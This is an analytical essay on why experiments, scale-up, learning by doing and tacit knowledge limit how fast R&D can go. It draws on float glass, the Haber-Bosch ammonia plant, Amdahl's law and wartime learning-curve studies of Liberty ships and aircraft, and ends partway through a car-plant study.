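# How experiments, learning by doing and tacit know-how limit the speed of research and development

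## Experiments, learning by doing and tacit knowledge: the basic ideas

Research and development (R&D) turns ideas into products or processes that people can use. It requires ideas, trials of those ideas, practice in production, and skills that nobody has managed to write down. Each of these takes time, and how much time matters for predicting what happens as ideas become easier to generate, for instance because AI systems can propose molecules and designs faster than people can test them.

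### One invention from start to finish: float glass

Most flat glass today is made by the float process. Molten glass flows onto a bath of molten tin, spreads flat, cools as it moves and leaves the bath as a continuous ribbon that needs no polishing. The British firm Pilkington Brothers developed the process in the 1950s under the engineer Alastair Pilkington.

The idea of floating glass on tin was old. Henry Bessemer thought of it in the mid-19th century, according to GW-News' *Glass basics how float glass process has revolutionised glass industry*, and William Heal patented the principle in the United States in 1902. A second American, H. K. Hitchcock, patented something similar in 1905. Neither patent led to a working process, according to Inventricity's *Pilkington Glass*, and Pilkington later admitted that he might never have tried had he known about these failures.

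According to Pilkington's own account, *Invention of Float Glass*, he began experimenting in December 1952 and soon had a flat but imperfect piece of glass. A pilot plant 12 inches wide followed in early 1953. The slow part was scale-up, which means turning a laboratory result into a process that works at production size. One flat piece did not prove that the process could make good glass around the clock, as a glassworks must. Oxygen and sulphur reacted with the tin and left specks on the glass, so the team had to seal the bath under a mixture of nitrogen and hydrogen and learn to control the vapours. The firm decided in 1955 to build full-size machines, but did not get a good sheet out of one until July 1958. Pilkington's *Pioneers and trailblazers* reports hundreds of flawed pieces along the way.

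Even then, nobody fully understood why the process worked. Three months into production, the engineers rebuilt the tin bath and the process failed completely. According to Inventricity, it took another three months to work out that the first good glass had been a fluke, and that the surface depended on the relative temperatures of the glass and tin and on the rate of cooling. Pilkington announced the process in January 1959, but it became consistently reliable and profitable only in 1962–3, according to the company's own biography of the inventor.

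| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Start of experiments to pilot plant | December 1952 to early 1953 | a few months |
| Pilot plant to first good full-size sheet | early 1953 to July 1958 | about five and a half years |
| First good sheet to reliable, profitable production | July 1958 to 1962–3 | roughly four or five years |

So the original idea accounts for almost none of the decade. I would not lean too hard on this, though.

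Most of the dates come from the company's own histories, and they do not separate weeks spent waiting for a furnace from weeks spent interpreting results. The work also needed many further ideas, such as the sealed bath, and most came only after a trial had gone wrong. The sources disagree about the cost, which the company puts at £28 million and Inventricity at £7 million. The lower figure fits the $20 million in Time's *Britain Pilkington Shines Again* at the exchange rate of the period.

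Some new processes take less than a decade. *The Factory as a Learning Laboratory*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an American steel maker that went from a sketch on a napkin to the first slab in 27 months, including modelling, pilot runs and construction.

### Experiments

The innovation scholar Eric von Hippel, in *The Problem-Solving Process*, breaks trial and error into four steps. Developers conceive a solution, build a prototype, run it and analyse what happened. They mostly learn what they had failed to predict, and they use it in the next round. Coming up with ideas more easily speeds up the first step and perhaps the fourth, but does little to speed up building and running the prototype.

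The speed of experimentation can be measured by cycle time or throughput. Cycle time is the time from choosing an experiment to having its result. Throughput is the number of experiments completed in a given period, including those run in parallel. If a furnace trial takes a month, one furnace gives twelve results a year and ten furnaces give 120. But if each trial depends on the result of the last, ten furnaces still allow only twelve successive rounds of learning a year. More money can increase throughput fairly easily, but cycle time often depends on how long glass takes to cool or a patient takes to recover.

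Researchers can get around a slow experiment by using a proxy test, a cheaper or faster substitute for the test that finally matters. Car makers simulate crashes on computers. Drug developers try a molecule on a purified enzyme, then on tissue cultures and animals, before they give it to patients. A simplified test can even give clearer results than the real one, because it leaves out everything irrelevant to the question.

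The usefulness of a proxy is limited by its predictive validity, meaning how well its results match those of the test that finally matters. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) gives an example from a computer manufacturer. Its engineers had built a robot arm to press components onto circuit boards, where the legs of each component would rest on small mounds of solder paste. In the laboratory they used adhesive tape instead of paste, because paste would have meant following costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory the components slid sideways off the mounds, a problem that no number of trials with tape would have revealed.

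### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is improvement in cost, speed or quality that comes from producing or using a thing rather than from separate research. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the phrase standard in 1962. It covers learning by users as well as makers. For example, the cost of maintaining a jet engine may fall to 30 percent of its initial level after a decade of service.

To find out why people must learn by doing, von Hippel and Tyre studied the early factory use of two new machines, a robot arm and a laser device that inspected solder paste. They interviewed the people involved and found 27 problems serious enough to need repair, 22 of which had surprised both developers and users. For example, the robot's camera could not pick out the metal patterns on light yellow boards. Factory staff knew that board colours varied, but the samples they had sent to the developers happened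 to be green, and nobody thought to ask about other colours.

For 15 of the 22 problems, the relevant information existed in the factory when the engineers designed the machine, and the designers had it for 10 of those 15. The other seven problems came from later changes. In one case, engineers working on something else thinned the coating on the boards, and the laser began to reflect off the metal underneath.

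On a generous reading, a designer who asked every question and followed every chain of cause and effect could have prevented 15 of the 22 surprises. That would have been very hard, because a circuit board has countless properties, and its colour became relevant only once the engineers had chosen a particular camera and lighting. The other seven could not have been prevented at the design stage. This split is at best suggestive evidence of how far better thinking could replace practice, because the sample is small and comes from a single firm, and causes look more predictable in hindsight.

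Economists usually describe learning by doing with a curve:

C(x) = a · x^(−b)

Here C(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, a is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was to begin with. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost or labour falls each time cumulative output doubles, is therefore

1 − 2^(−b)

With b = 0.322, 2^(−b) is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20 percent, the figure the engineer Theodore Wright reported for aircraft labour in 1936. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The 1,024th unit, ten doublings after the first, takes about 107 hours.

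The delay arises because the formula depends on cumulative output rather than time. A factory that makes 100 units a year will have made 200 by the end of its second year, 400 by the end of its fourth and 800 by the end of its eighth. Each 20 percent saving therefore takes twice as long as the one before unless the factory expands, which it can do only if there is demand for the product.

However, a good fit to the curve is weak evidence about causes. If output grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative output doubles at regular intervals, so steady improvement from any other cause, including research, would produce the same curve. Bigger factories also tend to have lower unit costs regardless of experience. And manufacturers may learn little from volume alone. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces the learning curve in chip making to deliberate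 efforts to improve yield, the share of manufactured units that work, rather than to production volume itself.

### Tacit knowledge

Some of what people learn by practice is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. It passes mainly through practice and personal contact, whereas people can write down explicit knowledge, store it and pass it on without meeting. The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009; first published in 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

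Polanyi's standard example is the bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small movements, but she may not know how she does it, or may be wrong about it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the movements without attending to them. If she shifts her attention to the movements, she can no longer ride properly. Polanyi thought intellectual skills work the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but has to learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, under a teacher.

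Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. Instructions always leave a gap that the pupil has to bridge by intelligent effort, and in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say. Polanyi conceded that part of a skill can be made explicit, for example when a motion study identifies some of its movements, but the pupil still has to find the knack of putting them together.

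An R&D team may therefore be unable to reproduce a process even with a complete set of documents. Von Hippel cites a study by David Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which moving the information accounted for 2 to 59 percent of total project cost, with an average of 19 percent. The technologies were fully developed, and both sides cooperated. Information can also be expensive to move because there is a lot of it or because the receiving firm lacks the background to understand it, so these figures do not measure tacit knowledge. They do show that moving know-how costs money even when nobody is trying to hide it.

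### Learning before doing

*Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (Pisano, 1996) examines an alternative to learning in the factory. Developers can work out a process in the laboratory before production starts when their theory is good enough for laboratory results to hold in the plant. The laboratory is then a proxy test for the factory with high predictive validity.

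Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, had already tested the idea on 23 projects to develop manufacturing processes for drugs. For drugs made by conventional chemistry, which has deep theory behind it, projects that put more emphasis on laboratory work finished sooner. In biotechnology, where making the product was still closer to an art, extra laboratory work did not seem to shorten development. This is only a correlation across 23 projects, and biotechnology has had three decades to mature since. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that better theory can reduce the need for practice in the plant by letting developers learn in the laboratory or on a computer instead.

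### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the step that sets the pace of a whole process, and speeding up the other steps helps only so much. Amdahl (1967) applied this idea to computers with many processors. About 40 percent of the instructions in typical programs were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. He argued that even if engineers cut this share by half or somewhat more, it would limit the speedup from extra processors to a factor of five to seven.

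His paper contains no equations; the formula came later. UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university course page, gives it for N processors, and it carries over to any process with a part that somebody can speed up. If that part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) and never passes it.

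Suppose a project takes ten years, with two spent on ideas and eight on experiments, scale-up and learning in production, so p is 0.2. If the work on ideas went ten times faster, the project would take 8.2 years. If that work were instant, the project would still take eight years, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Halving the other eight years instead would cut the project to six years, a speed-up of 1.67 times.

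The weak point is the assumption that the remaining work would still take eight years. Better ideas might reduce the number of experiments needed, because the team could pick the right trial sooner or trust a simulation in place of a pilot plant. If instant ideas also halved the remaining work, the project would take four years, a 2.5-fold speed-up. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and much of the disagreement about the effect of plentiful ideas is about the size of this elasticity.

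Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the task is fixed. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that on larger problems the sequential share of the work can shrink to almost nothing, which makes using many processors very efficient. A laboratory with abundant ideas might likewise start fifty projects instead of five. It would finish more projects if it had enough equipment and skilled people, but each one would still take eight years.

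## The ammonia catalyst and plant, 1909 to 1913

Ammonia is a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, and nearly all synthetic nitrogen fertiliser is made from it. Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops cannot use it in that form. Until 1914, nitrate from Chile supplied two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser, according to *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015).

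In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia directly from its elements in an apparatus less than a metre high. Four years later the German chemical company BASF was making 20 tons a day at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen. BASF first had to find a cheap catalyst and build a reactor that would not burst, and the reactor took longer.

### Pressure and heat

The reaction is

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

It runs in both directions and settles at an equilibrium, where ammonia breaks up as fast as it forms. Four volumes of gas turn into two, so squeezing the mixture favours ammonia. For gases that behave ideally,

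x(NH₃)² / [x(N₂) · x(H₂)³] = K · P²

Here each x is the share of that gas in the mixture, P is the total pressure, and K depends only on the temperature. As long as ammonia is a small part of the mixture, its share rises roughly in proportion to the pressure. Haber had obtained 0.005 percent ammonia at 1,000°C and ordinary pressure. At 200 atmospheres the formula gives about 1 percent.

Cooling the gas also raises the yield, because forming ammonia releases heat and K therefore gets smaller as the temperature rises. Haber calculated a yield of 8 percent at 600°C and 200 atmospheres. In a cool gas, however, ammonia forms far too slowly, because the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule hold together so tightly that almost none of the molecules split.

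The solution is a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. It lets the reaction run fast enough at a lower temperature, though it does not itself change the equilibrium.

As with float glass, the idea was older than the invention. The French chemist Henri Le Châtelier saw in 1900 that pressure, temperature and a catalyst would allow a workable compromise, and he filed a patent in 1901. He stopped the work after his apparatus exploded.

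### From Karlsruhe to Oppau

BASF's research director visited Haber in Karlsruhe in March 1908, and two research contracts followed. Haber's assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, built a steel apparatus that passed nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst. It condensed the ammonia and sent the unreacted gas over the catalyst again, so a low yield on each pass was tolerable.

In one version that Travis gives, BASF sent the head of its nitrogen work, Carl Bosch, to see Haber's apparatus on 1 July 1909, along with the chemist Alwin Mittasch and a mechanic. A bolt on one of the seals gave way under the pressure, and Bosch went home. The other two stayed, and the next day liquid ammonia began to appear.

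| Date | Step | Months since the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 1909 | Haber's apparatus makes liquid ammonia for BASF's visitors | 0 |
| 9 January 1910 | BASF's German patent on mixed catalysts | 6 |
| 1910 | First production tubes burst after 80 hours | not recorded |
| 12 February 1911 | BASF's German patent on a lined reactor | 19 |
| 5 March 1911 | Successful tests of a four-metre lined reactor | 20 |
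| 9 September 1913 | Production starts at Oppau | 50 |

BASF worked on the catalyst, the reactor and the hydrogen supply at the same time, so the table shows when each step was finished but is little help in estimating how long each would have taken alone.

### Mittasch's catalyst search

Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a rare metal. Estimates of the world's stock at the time run from a couple of hundred grams to several dozen kilograms, and even the highest was too little for industrial use. Uranium also worked, but it was expensive, and traces of oxygen or water ruined it. Mittasch had to find a cheap catalyst that would last.

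His colleague George Stern designed a small test reactor that held about two grams of catalyst. Bosch (1932) reports in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, that BASF built 24 of them and ran them day and night for years. Each test was slow because the chemists needed to know whether a catalyst worked and whether it would keep working.

Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, reports that the laboratory used up to 20 reactors at a time and tested 50 to 100 materials a week. That is 2.5 to 5 materials per reactor per week. At this pace, 2,000 tests would have taken roughly 8 to 15 years with one reactor and 20 to 40 weeks with twenty. Running reactors in parallel worked well because most tests did not have to wait for the results of others.

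Accounts of the number of tests differ widely, partly because they refer to different dates:

- Travis counts over 2,000 tests before the team recognised, in 1910, that iron with a small amount of another substance was an ideal catalyst.
- Tokyo Tech, the Japanese university, counts more than 10,000 experiments before the team succeeded in developing an iron catalyst fit for the 1913 plants.
- Bosch gives 20,000, a number that the tests reached "over the years", counting both the discovery of the catalysts and their later improvement.

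Some later accounts attribute all 20,000 experiments to the discovery. The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*, for example, says Mittasch needed "some 20,000 experiments to perfect" the catalyst. If "perfect" means ready for Oppau, Johnson's weekly rate makes this unlikely. About 219 weeks passed between the demonstration and the opening of the plant, so the laboratory would have had to test catalysts at nearly its top rate from the first week. The discovery itself probably took a tenth as many tests.

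Pure iron had disappointed everyone who tried it as a catalyst. In the usual account, a sample of Swedish magnetite, an iron ore, then did far better, and Mittasch concluded that something in the ore other than iron was responsible. Haber wrote to BASF's board in 1910 that he and his colleagues had tried pure iron hundreds of times, and that iron finally worked "in an impure state".

Mittasch's team then deliberately added substances to iron to see which ones helped as promoters, the chemists' term for such additives. The best recipe was porous iron with alumina (aluminium oxide) and an alkali. BASF's British patent *Synthetic Production of Ammonia*, dated 16 August 1910, shows how widely the team had searched. It covers compounds of magnesium, beryllium, aluminium, the alkali and rare earth metals, and several other elements, including zirconium and tungsten.

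Mixtures make the search much harder. With 30 possible additives there are 30 ways to add one, 435 ways to add two and 4,060 ways to add three, not counting different amounts of each. Mittasch could never have tried everything, but existing knowledge guided his search. BASF already knew a lot about additives and catalyst poisons from making sulphuric acid, and the team had a rough idea of what the promoters did. A BASF patent of April 1910 suggested that they form a fine skeleton inside the iron and keep its surface from deteriorating.

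### Why the reactors burst

Bosch's first two production tubes had steel walls about 30 millimetres thick. He put them in a reinforced concrete chamber well away from the busy parts of the works, and both burst after 80 hours.

The problem had not appeared in the small test reactors, which were a good proxy for how a catalyst would behave in production but a poor one for how the steel would. Air kept their pressure-bearing outer walls cool, while the production tubes were heated from outside, so their walls were hot. Haber had once run a somewhat larger reactor, but only for an hour or two.

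The inner part of the burst walls had turned brittle. Bosch first suspected nitrogen, because the literature described a brittle compound of nitrogen and iron, whereas hydrogen seemed harmless. Chemical analysis found no nitrogen. Bosch, who had started his career as a metallurgist, then examined the metal's structure under a microscope, a method that chemical engineers hardly used.

Ordinary steel gets its strength from carbon, which sits in grains of a material called pearlite. The pearlite had disappeared from the damaged part of the wall because hydrogen had seeped into the hot steel and removed the carbon. Later work showed that the hydrogen and carbon formed methane, which was trapped at very high pressure and cracked the metal from within.

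The team knew the cause but did not immediately find a cure. They tried protecting the steel with other metals, but hydrogen either destroyed them or passed straight through. A copper coil became completely permeable to gas in 40 hours. Insulating the steel from the heat also failed, because porous insulation fills with compressed hydrogen, which conducts heat very well.

Bosch eventually accepted that hydrogen would get into the iron and ruin it. A reactor wall has to keep the gas in and hold the pressure, and he used a separate layer for each. A thin lining of soft iron kept the gas in. The lining still went brittle, but a thick steel jacket fitted tightly around it held the pressure and kept it from cracking. Small holes drilled through the jacket let out any hydrogen that seeped through the lining, before it could build up pressure and attack the steel.

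This worked in March 1911, but the Oppau plant did not start up until 30 months later. The jackets were now safe from hydrogen, but the external heating weakened them until they buckled and cracked, and several exploded. Bosch instead heated the reactor from inside by burning a little of the hydrogen. Existing compressors ran for at most half a day without stopping, and every stoppage upset the whole plant for hours. BASF spent years developing compressors that could run for six months. It also had to build its own valves and measuring instruments, and, according to BASF's *Ammonia synthesis*, it opened a laboratory for testing materials in 1912.

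It is unclear how much of the 30 months BASF spent on these problems. It also had to build a large factory and learn to make cheap, pure hydrogen. Bosch's lecture is the best source on the engineering, but he gave it two decades later and did not say how long each trial took.

### What theory could have replaced

Theory had already saved a great deal of experimenting, because Haber could use thermodynamics to work out which pressures and temperatures were worth trying. The physical chemist Walther Nernst had disputed Haber's early measurements, but Nernst's own theory of the equilibrium later reassured BASF that Haber's figures were sound, according to Johnson.

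No theory of the time could predict which solid would make a good catalyst. Johnson concludes that there was no way to find one "except to manufacture and test each possibility". Bosch said in 1932 that his firm had needed many years of study, and recent theory, to explain what the promoters did. According to Tokyo Tech, the reaction mechanism was first clarified around 1940. From the 1970s onwards, the German chemist Gerhard Ertl established the main steps through experiments on clean iron surfaces, which contributed to his 2007 Nobel Prize. A nitrogen molecule lands on the iron and splits, which is the slow step, and hydrogen atoms then join each nitrogen atom one at a time.

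If Mittasch had known all this in 1909 and picked promoted iron on the first day, he would have saved about six months of searching. Oppau might still have opened on much the same date because the reactor was not ready, which is another example of Amdahl's law. With the catalyst settled, Bosch could perhaps have started on the large reactor a little earlier, so the plant might have opened slightly sooner.

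Theory could have made a much bigger difference if it had led to a different catalyst. Iron needed at least 400 to 450°C, and at that temperature hydrogen wrecked unprotected steel within hours or days. A cheap catalyst that worked in a much cooler reactor would have solved Mittasch's problem and most of Bosch's. But chemists have understood the mechanism for decades and industry still mostly uses iron, so better theory in 1909 probably would not have produced such a catalyst.

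Someone who asked whether hot, compressed hydrogen would react with the carbon in steel might well have predicted the hydrogen damage from theory too. But nobody had much reason to ask, and the existing literature pointed to nitrogen. The team found the cause with an 80-hour trial and a microscope. Finding a design that survived took more trials and much longer.

The industrial catalyst has changed little since. Manufacturers compete mainly over which iron oxide to start from, which then turns into metallic iron inside the reactor. Clariant's *AmoMax™ 10* (2014), a product page revised in February 2026, advertises a catalyst based on wustite and claims much higher activity than for the traditional magnetite. Topsoe's *Optimization of time proven catalyst boosts conversion and efficiency* reports that wustite catalysts lost 30 percent of their activity in an ageing test, against 10 percent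 for magnetite. Both companies are promoting their own products, so neither claim is conclusive. But a catalyst that starts out more active can still be less durable, which is why Mittasch's tests had to run for so long.

### Searching by computer

Chemists can now calculate how strongly a surface holds each molecule that forms on the way to ammonia, so they can screen materials without making them. In *Reaction-Network-Level Discovery of Ammonia Synthesis Catalysts via Ten-Million-Scale Generative Exploration*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on about two million catalyst structures and used it to generate some 15 million candidates for each of four intermediate molecules. A second network estimated binding energies for a selection of the candidates, and 279 combinations of elements passed a deliberately loose threshold for all four molecules.

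The 279 include iron and ruthenium, two metals that industry already uses, so the method can at least recover known answers. The team then made slower, more exact calculations for a handful of the others, which revealed problems that a search limited to the first step, splitting nitrogen, would have missed. Iron with vanadium looked promising for that step, with an energy barrier of 0.72 electronvolts, but the next step, adding hydrogen, had a higher barrier of 1.12. Copper with zirconium also split nitrogen readily, but then held the nitrogen atoms so firmly that adding hydrogen became very unfavourable.

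The paper reports no laboratory tests of the candidates. At the rate Johnson gives, Mittasch's laboratory could have tested one sample of each of the 279 in three to six weeks. Each candidate is a list of elements without fixed proportions, so the laboratory would then have had to test different proportions. The calculations also do not show how long a catalyst would last or how impure gas would affect it.

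Mikek, Humphrey and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction and Screening of η-carbide-type Nitrides for Ammonia Synthesis*, looked for materials for a different process, in which a solid gives up some of its own nitrogen to make ammonia and then takes more from nitrogen gas. They calculated the energy this change requires in many metal nitrides and identified two that contain tungsten and several more complex ones. So far experimenters have demonstrated the full cycle only with a nitride of cobalt and molybdenum. When another group tried the iron version of that material, the nitrogen-poor form that the cycle needs did not appear.

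Neither search has produced a replacement for the catalysts used in industry. Mikek and colleagues write that the industry still uses fused iron or ruthenium-based catalysts, and there seems to be no public report of an ammonia plant running on a material found with machine learning. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about what companies are testing in private, since they have little reason to publish a promising catalyst before selling it.

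## American ships and aircraft in the Second World War

During the Second World War, American shipyards and aircraft factories built hundreds or thousands of copies of the same ship or bomber, and the later ones took far less labour than the early ones. Economists have long treated this as some of the best evidence for learning by doing. They still argue about how much of the reduction came from experience, because the factories were also installing machinery, hiring workers and changing their methods.

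### Wright's curve and Arrow's theory

Theodore Wright, whose 1936 paper made the learning curve famous, was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. He had little data. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another fewer than 40. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve, although military planners had been using the idea for at least a decade.

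Besides greater skill, Wright thought that fewer design changes interrupted the workers, that the factory spread its set-up time over more aeroplanes, and that better tooling let it use less skilled labour. Mishina points out that these three explanations are almost exactly the reasons Adam Smith gave for why a large pin factory outperforms a man making pins alone, so Wright's curve may partly reflect the scale of production.

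Arrow put learning by doing at the centre of his 1962 theory of growth. According to *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012), he measured experience by cumulative gross investment, meaning all the capital that firms had ever installed. The Horndal ironworks in Sweden was an early example of learning without investment. Its output per worker-hour rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years, although the owners only repaired and replaced existing equipment.

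### The Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a standard welded cargo ship that the US government began ordering in 1941. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), a draft based on records in the US National Archives. The yards made large sections of each ship in prefabrication areas. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the ways, the berths where workers assembled the hull before launch.

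Thompson's figures for the four largest yards show how much faster the work became:

| Yard | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, last ship | Days to build, first ship | Days to build, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship (Los Angeles) | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

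Richmond once built a ship in seven days, but that was a publicity stunt, and its next fastest took 25.

In 1945 Allen Searle calculated that labour per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output. Calship built 336 Liberty ships, a little over eight doublings, so the fall from its first ship to its last works out at about 14 percent per doubling.

Leonard Rapping's 1965 study, which became the standard reference, used data from 15 yards and controlled for hours worked and the number of shipways in each yard. A doubling of cumulative output was associated with 11 to 34 percent more output from the same hours and shipways, and the calendar date made no significant difference. The economist Robert Lucas later called the ships "the best evidence I know of" on productivity growth on the job. He particularly liked how clean the experiment seemed, since each yard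 made the same product repeatedly.

### Ships that cracked

However, the ships were not quite the same product. In January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* split in two while docked in calm water in Oregon. By June 1946, fractures had sunk or endangered 103 Liberty ships, and another 291 had developed less serious fractures.

Thompson compared labour hours with later fractures for 306 ships from Calship. Among ships the yard began before May 1943, the predicted risk of a fracture rose from about zero for those that took the most labour to nearly a third for those that took the least. Some welders on bonus pay had dropped loose metal into the grooves between plates and welded over it, which was fast but made a weak joint. The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, had told the yards in early 1942 that getting ships out early was more important than full durability.

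So the yards saved some labour by doing worse work. Thompson estimates that this explains little of the overall gain, because the expected cost of fractures, even with repairs and lost service included, never exceeded 3 percent of the labour the first ship required. He had to guess the cost of each fracture, but he reports that much higher or lower guesses would not change the conclusion.

The design changes are a clearer case of learning from use. After the *Schenectady* broke, the government set up a board that funded more than thirty research projects, and the yards received important design changes between February and April 1943. Thompson estimates that these changes cut the risk for the fastest-built ships from about a third to a tenth. Closer supervision of welders may also have helped, since officials were investigating bad welding in the same months. The yards had launched hundreds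 of ships before the problem came to light, but reducing it then took only a few months.

### Experience or equipment

Rapping had measured each yard's capital by its number of ways, which hardly changed. Thompson found the spending approvals for Calship. The yard's first 14 ways and their supporting facilities accounted for $9.1 million, only a third of the eventual total. Later approvals paid for additions including more prefabrication buildings, automatic welding equipment and bigger cranes. The approval for the cranes came after Calship had started 50 ships.

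Equipment and experience therefore grew together, so in a regression that leaves out equipment, the estimated effect of experience will include gains that came from the cranes. When Thompson ran Rapping's regression on Calship alone, he got a coefficient of 0.30 on cumulative output. When he replaced cumulative output with cumulative capital spending, he got 0.34. The Calship data thus provide little basis for separating the effect of experience from that of equipment.

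Managers may have learned from experience which equipment to buy, in which case the investment was itself a form of learning. Thompson replies that the large approvals came with new contracts that the government signed after Pearl Harbor and heavy losses to torpedoes. This explains when the yard got the money, but not how anyone knew what to spend it on. Thompson himself mentions that the vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission went from yard to yard telling each one what the others were doing better. Arrow measured experience by investment, so he might not have seen much conflict between investment and learning as explanations.

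Thompson's 1997 draft ends by trying to divide up the productivity gains at Calship by cause. He attributes the 45 percent fall in labour over the first twenty ships to the yard being unfinished, and most of the rest to capital. This leaves about 5 percent unexplained on average, and he concludes that there is "no room for learning by doing".

That conclusion is too strong. There is good evidence that the unfinished yard slowed down the early ships. The twenty-first ship took 119 days, while the one Calship had started two weeks earlier took 157. But a learning rate of 14 percent would also predict a fall of about half over the first twenty ships, so Thompson has only assumed that the steepest part of the learning curve had another cause.

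The other reason is technical but more serious. Because his capital figures were rough, Thompson estimated the effect of capital from the part of its growth that cumulative output and the calendar date could predict. This is valid only if cumulative output has no effect of its own on labour, which is the point in dispute. If the workers did learn, the method would count their learning as an effect of capital. This may explain his implausibly large estimate that 1 percent more capital cut labour per ship by 1.6 percent.

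Thompson is more cautious in the journal version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001). He reports that estimates of the rate of learning are sensitive to the new capital data, and that part of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality. I think this evidence shows that the older estimates were too high, but the true rate need not be anywhere near zero.

### Separating experience from time

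Other researchers have looked for a better experiment than a single shipyard. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, wanted to separate the effect of making more from improvement that would have happened anyway. In simplified form, their question is how large b and g are in

log C = a − b · log E − g · t

where C is unit cost, E is experience (cumulative output) and t is time. In peacetime, log E and t usually rise together too steadily to separate, but wartime output shot up and then fell. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, went into production in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring.

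Wartime production also makes it easier to tell whether higher output lowers costs. Normally, low costs can also raise output, because falling prices attract buyers. But armies ordered tanks and aircraft because they needed them at the front, and price mattered much less.

Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data on more than 500 military products and a set of price indices. They found that experience and time each explained roughly half of the average fall in cost. The effect of experience varied widely between products, from a steep fall in cost to almost none.

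"Experience" in this study covers anything that grows with a product's cumulative output, including research and new machinery. The authors acknowledge that they cannot separate these, so their result does not contradict Thompson's. "Time" covers any improvement that does not depend on how much of the product a factory has made, such as methods borrowed from other industries.

### Learning by necessity

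Officials might also have given more orders to the factories that were improving fastest. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) argues that they did, and that traditional learning regressions show clear signs of it. Even if the army's total demand did not depend on cost, officials still had to choose which plant would make the next batch of bombers.

To solve this problem, Ilzetzki predicts each plant's monthly output from the number of aircraft of the same type, such as fighters, that all the other plants made. Whether the country needed more fighters or more bombers depended on military strategy, so demand predicted this way should have little to do with the plant's own efficiency. His data cover 61 plants and 83 models.

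He finds that a 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. He measures productivity as output relative to both labour and capital, adjusted for how intensively the plant used its equipment, so the gain goes beyond what more machinery would explain. Plants already running close to capacity at the start of the war had productivity gains 60 to 100 percent larger than other plants in the year after a rise in demand.

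These plants had the strongest reason to change, because they could not meet new orders just by adding another shift. They sent more work to outside suppliers and did better at limiting absences. They were also more likely to switch from building aircraft almost by hand to production lines with standard parts, although Ilzetzki calls this evidence suggestive because it comes from news reports and company accounts. The industry made about 100,000 aeroplanes in 1944 alone. In 1940 two prominent economists had judged that the country lacked the capacity to make the 50,000 that President Roosevelt wanted.

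The method would fail if, for example, a shared new technique made all the fighter plants more productive at once, because output elsewhere would then rise for reasons unrelated to strategy. The busiest plants may also have differed in ways that are hard to measure, such as having better managers. Still, this is better evidence that demand can cause productivity growth than a simple learning curve is, and it suggests that much of the learning was deliberate.

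### Where a car plant kept its knowledge

None of the wartime studies traces an improvement from the worker who noticed a problem to the change that fixed it. Levitt and colleagues came much closer, using records from a modern car plant that had just redesigned its main model and reorganised its assembly line. The records covered hundreds of separate operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars. The equipment stayed essentially the same all year, so new machinery cannot explain the plant's improvement.

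The average car had about 70 defects in mid-August and about 20 eight weeks later. Levitt and colleagues put the fall at more than 80 percent in their introduction and 70 percent in their results, and the weekly averages fit the lower figure. Defects then fell gradually to about 10 per car. Over the year, they fell by roughly 19 percent with each doubling of output, and once the researchers accounted for output, time brought no further improvement. Separate inspections of finished cars found a similar drop, so workers had not simply stopped reporting problems.

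Seven weeks in, the plant added a second shift. Its workers had watched the first shift for only a week, and they were probably less experienced, because senior staff tended to choose the day shift. Yet the second shift had slightly fewer defects than the first from the beginning, which suggests that the knowledge did not lie in the first shift's own memory and skill.

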